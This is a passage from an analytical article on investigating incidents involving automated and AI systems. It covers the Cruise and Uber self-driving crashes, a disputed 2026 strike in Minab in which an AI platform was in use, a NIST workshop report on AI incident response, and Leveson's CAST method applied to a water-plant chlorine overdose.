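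Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. They played the video but didn't mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept the regulators from seeing it. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and judgement and found no deliberate attempt to mislead. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with US prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

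The third case remains unexplained. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's intelligence platform. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) covers press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web.

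| | Tempe | San Francisco | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system recorded | Sensor data, the software's classifications, and video of the road and operator | Camera video, sensor data and the software's decisions | No official account |
| Who held it | Uber, which helped the NTSB interpret it. The streaming service Hulu held records of what the operator's phone was playing | Cruise | Probably the US military and its contractors |
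| What came out | A public report with a second-by-second account | First an incomplete account to regulators, then a detailed report nearly four months later | Press reports and company statements |
| What changed in the design | Uber removed the one-second wait, kept earlier positions after a new classification, and left the Volvo's own emergency braking on | Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash | No official account of any change made because of the strike |

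Uber also tested its changes by replaying the sensor data from the crash through the revised software, which began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The result shows that the revised software could handle this recording, but it is little evidence of how the software would perform on other roads.

The public evidence on Minab can't support a similar analysis. Palantir's denial and Amodei's statement could both be true whether the intelligence was old, an analyst misread it or a warning never reached the person who approved the strike. To distinguish these explanations, investigators would need to know the date of each piece of intelligence, what the approver saw on screen and where any warning was sent. The Pentagon's later removal of Claude isn't evidence either, because the order came before the war began.

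### Evidence that other organisations hold

The workshop mentioned earlier took place on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry and academia. NIST, the US standards agency, published the workshop's findings as Internal Report 8621 on 2 November. Its announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI. The report covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Areas for future work include evidence collection, information sharing and a clearer division of responsibilities between those who develop, deploy and use a model.

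MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the report as saying that response procedures designed for ordinary software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. One reason is that a perfectly secure system can still cause harm through a wrong output. An investigator who looks only for an intruder would find nothing at the water plant. Participants also noted that prompts, outputs and records of tool use can be valuable evidence but may contain sensitive information.

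According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the report, model suppliers, cloud companies and resellers may also control the technical records. Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and commitments to provide evidence. Such terms would have helped the July investigation if nobody but the pump's maker had been able to read the controller's memory.

NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide and is considering a separate part on misuse and malfunction, but it has set no deadlines. The report collects the views of people who work on these problems, but doesn't test which methods help investigators find causes.

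ExecutiveGov also describes a September 2026 Senate bill that would create a five-member board, with no power to regulate, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The Cruise case is a good argument for such a board, as long as the board can obtain a company's original data and doesn't have to rely on the company's account of it.

### Looking beyond the person who approved

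The July timeline contains one obvious human decision, the approval at 14:03. The dose was right when the reviewer approved it, so more careful reviewing would have changed nothing. A manager in a hurry could still write "reviewer approved excessive dose", order retraining and close the file.

Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, developed a method that guards against this mistake. CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory, treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard, where "control" includes everything from a valve to a regulator. Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides the work into five parts:

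1. Collect the basic facts, including the hazard, the safety constraint that failed and the events, without assigning blame.
2. Draw the control structure, meaning who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. Examine each controller and ask why its actions seemed right at the time.
4. Look for problems that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes that nobody reviewed.
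5. Recommend improvements, assign them to people and check the results.

The third part does most to prevent a hasty verdict. Leveson warns against hindsight, which makes a mistake look obvious to anyone who knows how the story ended. Phrases such as "should have noticed" are a warning sign, because they compare people with an ideal and don't explain what they did. For the July overdose, the analysis might produce this:

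| Controller | What it did | Why it seemed right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Approved the extra dose | The readings, the hand test and the flow all supported it |
| Operator | Halved the flow while the command was waiting | The screen showed "accepted", which staff took to mean "done" |
| Pump controller | Ran a 16-minute-old command | Its maker had programmed it to finish a self-test, then run whatever was waiting |
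| Maintenance team | Fitted a stronger pump and left the monitor's setting alone | The form for replacing equipment asked only whether the pump fitted the pipes |
| Plant managers | Let the old switching point stand | The engineer who calculated it had left, and nobody had taken over the task |

The April pump replacement contributed to both faults. The new pump raised chlorine faster, and its controller added a queue between the final check and the action. Investigators who stopped at the stale approval might have fixed the queue but left the monitor with the wrong setting.

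Asking the same questions about the Tempe crash shifts attention from the operator to the company. The NTSB found that Uber could have checked on its operators by reviewing video from inside the cars but rarely did. Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one a few months before the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

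CAST takes much longer than naming a culprit, and an investigation that extends to managers and regulators has no natural stopping point. A list of ten contributing factors can also excuse everyone, including a person who knowingly broke a rule. Most of the support for the method comes from analysts applying it to accidents, not from trials comparing teams that used different methods on the same accident. CAST still seems the better choice for serious incidents, because blaming the reviewer leaves the pump, the queue and the form unchanged.

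The water company's recommendations follow from the table. The pump controller should reply "done" only after the feed has changed, and check the approval's conditions at that moment. The form for replacing equipment should require a new switching point. With the stronger pump, that point is 3.2 mg/L, which was also the plant's target after the storm, so the monitor would take over whenever the model reached its target. The company therefore has to limit the pump's speed or choose a lower target.

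Each change needs an owner and a test. To test the queue, an engineer could connect the controller to a dummy tank, start a self-test, send an approved command and then halve the simulated flow. The controller should refuse the command when the self-test ends.
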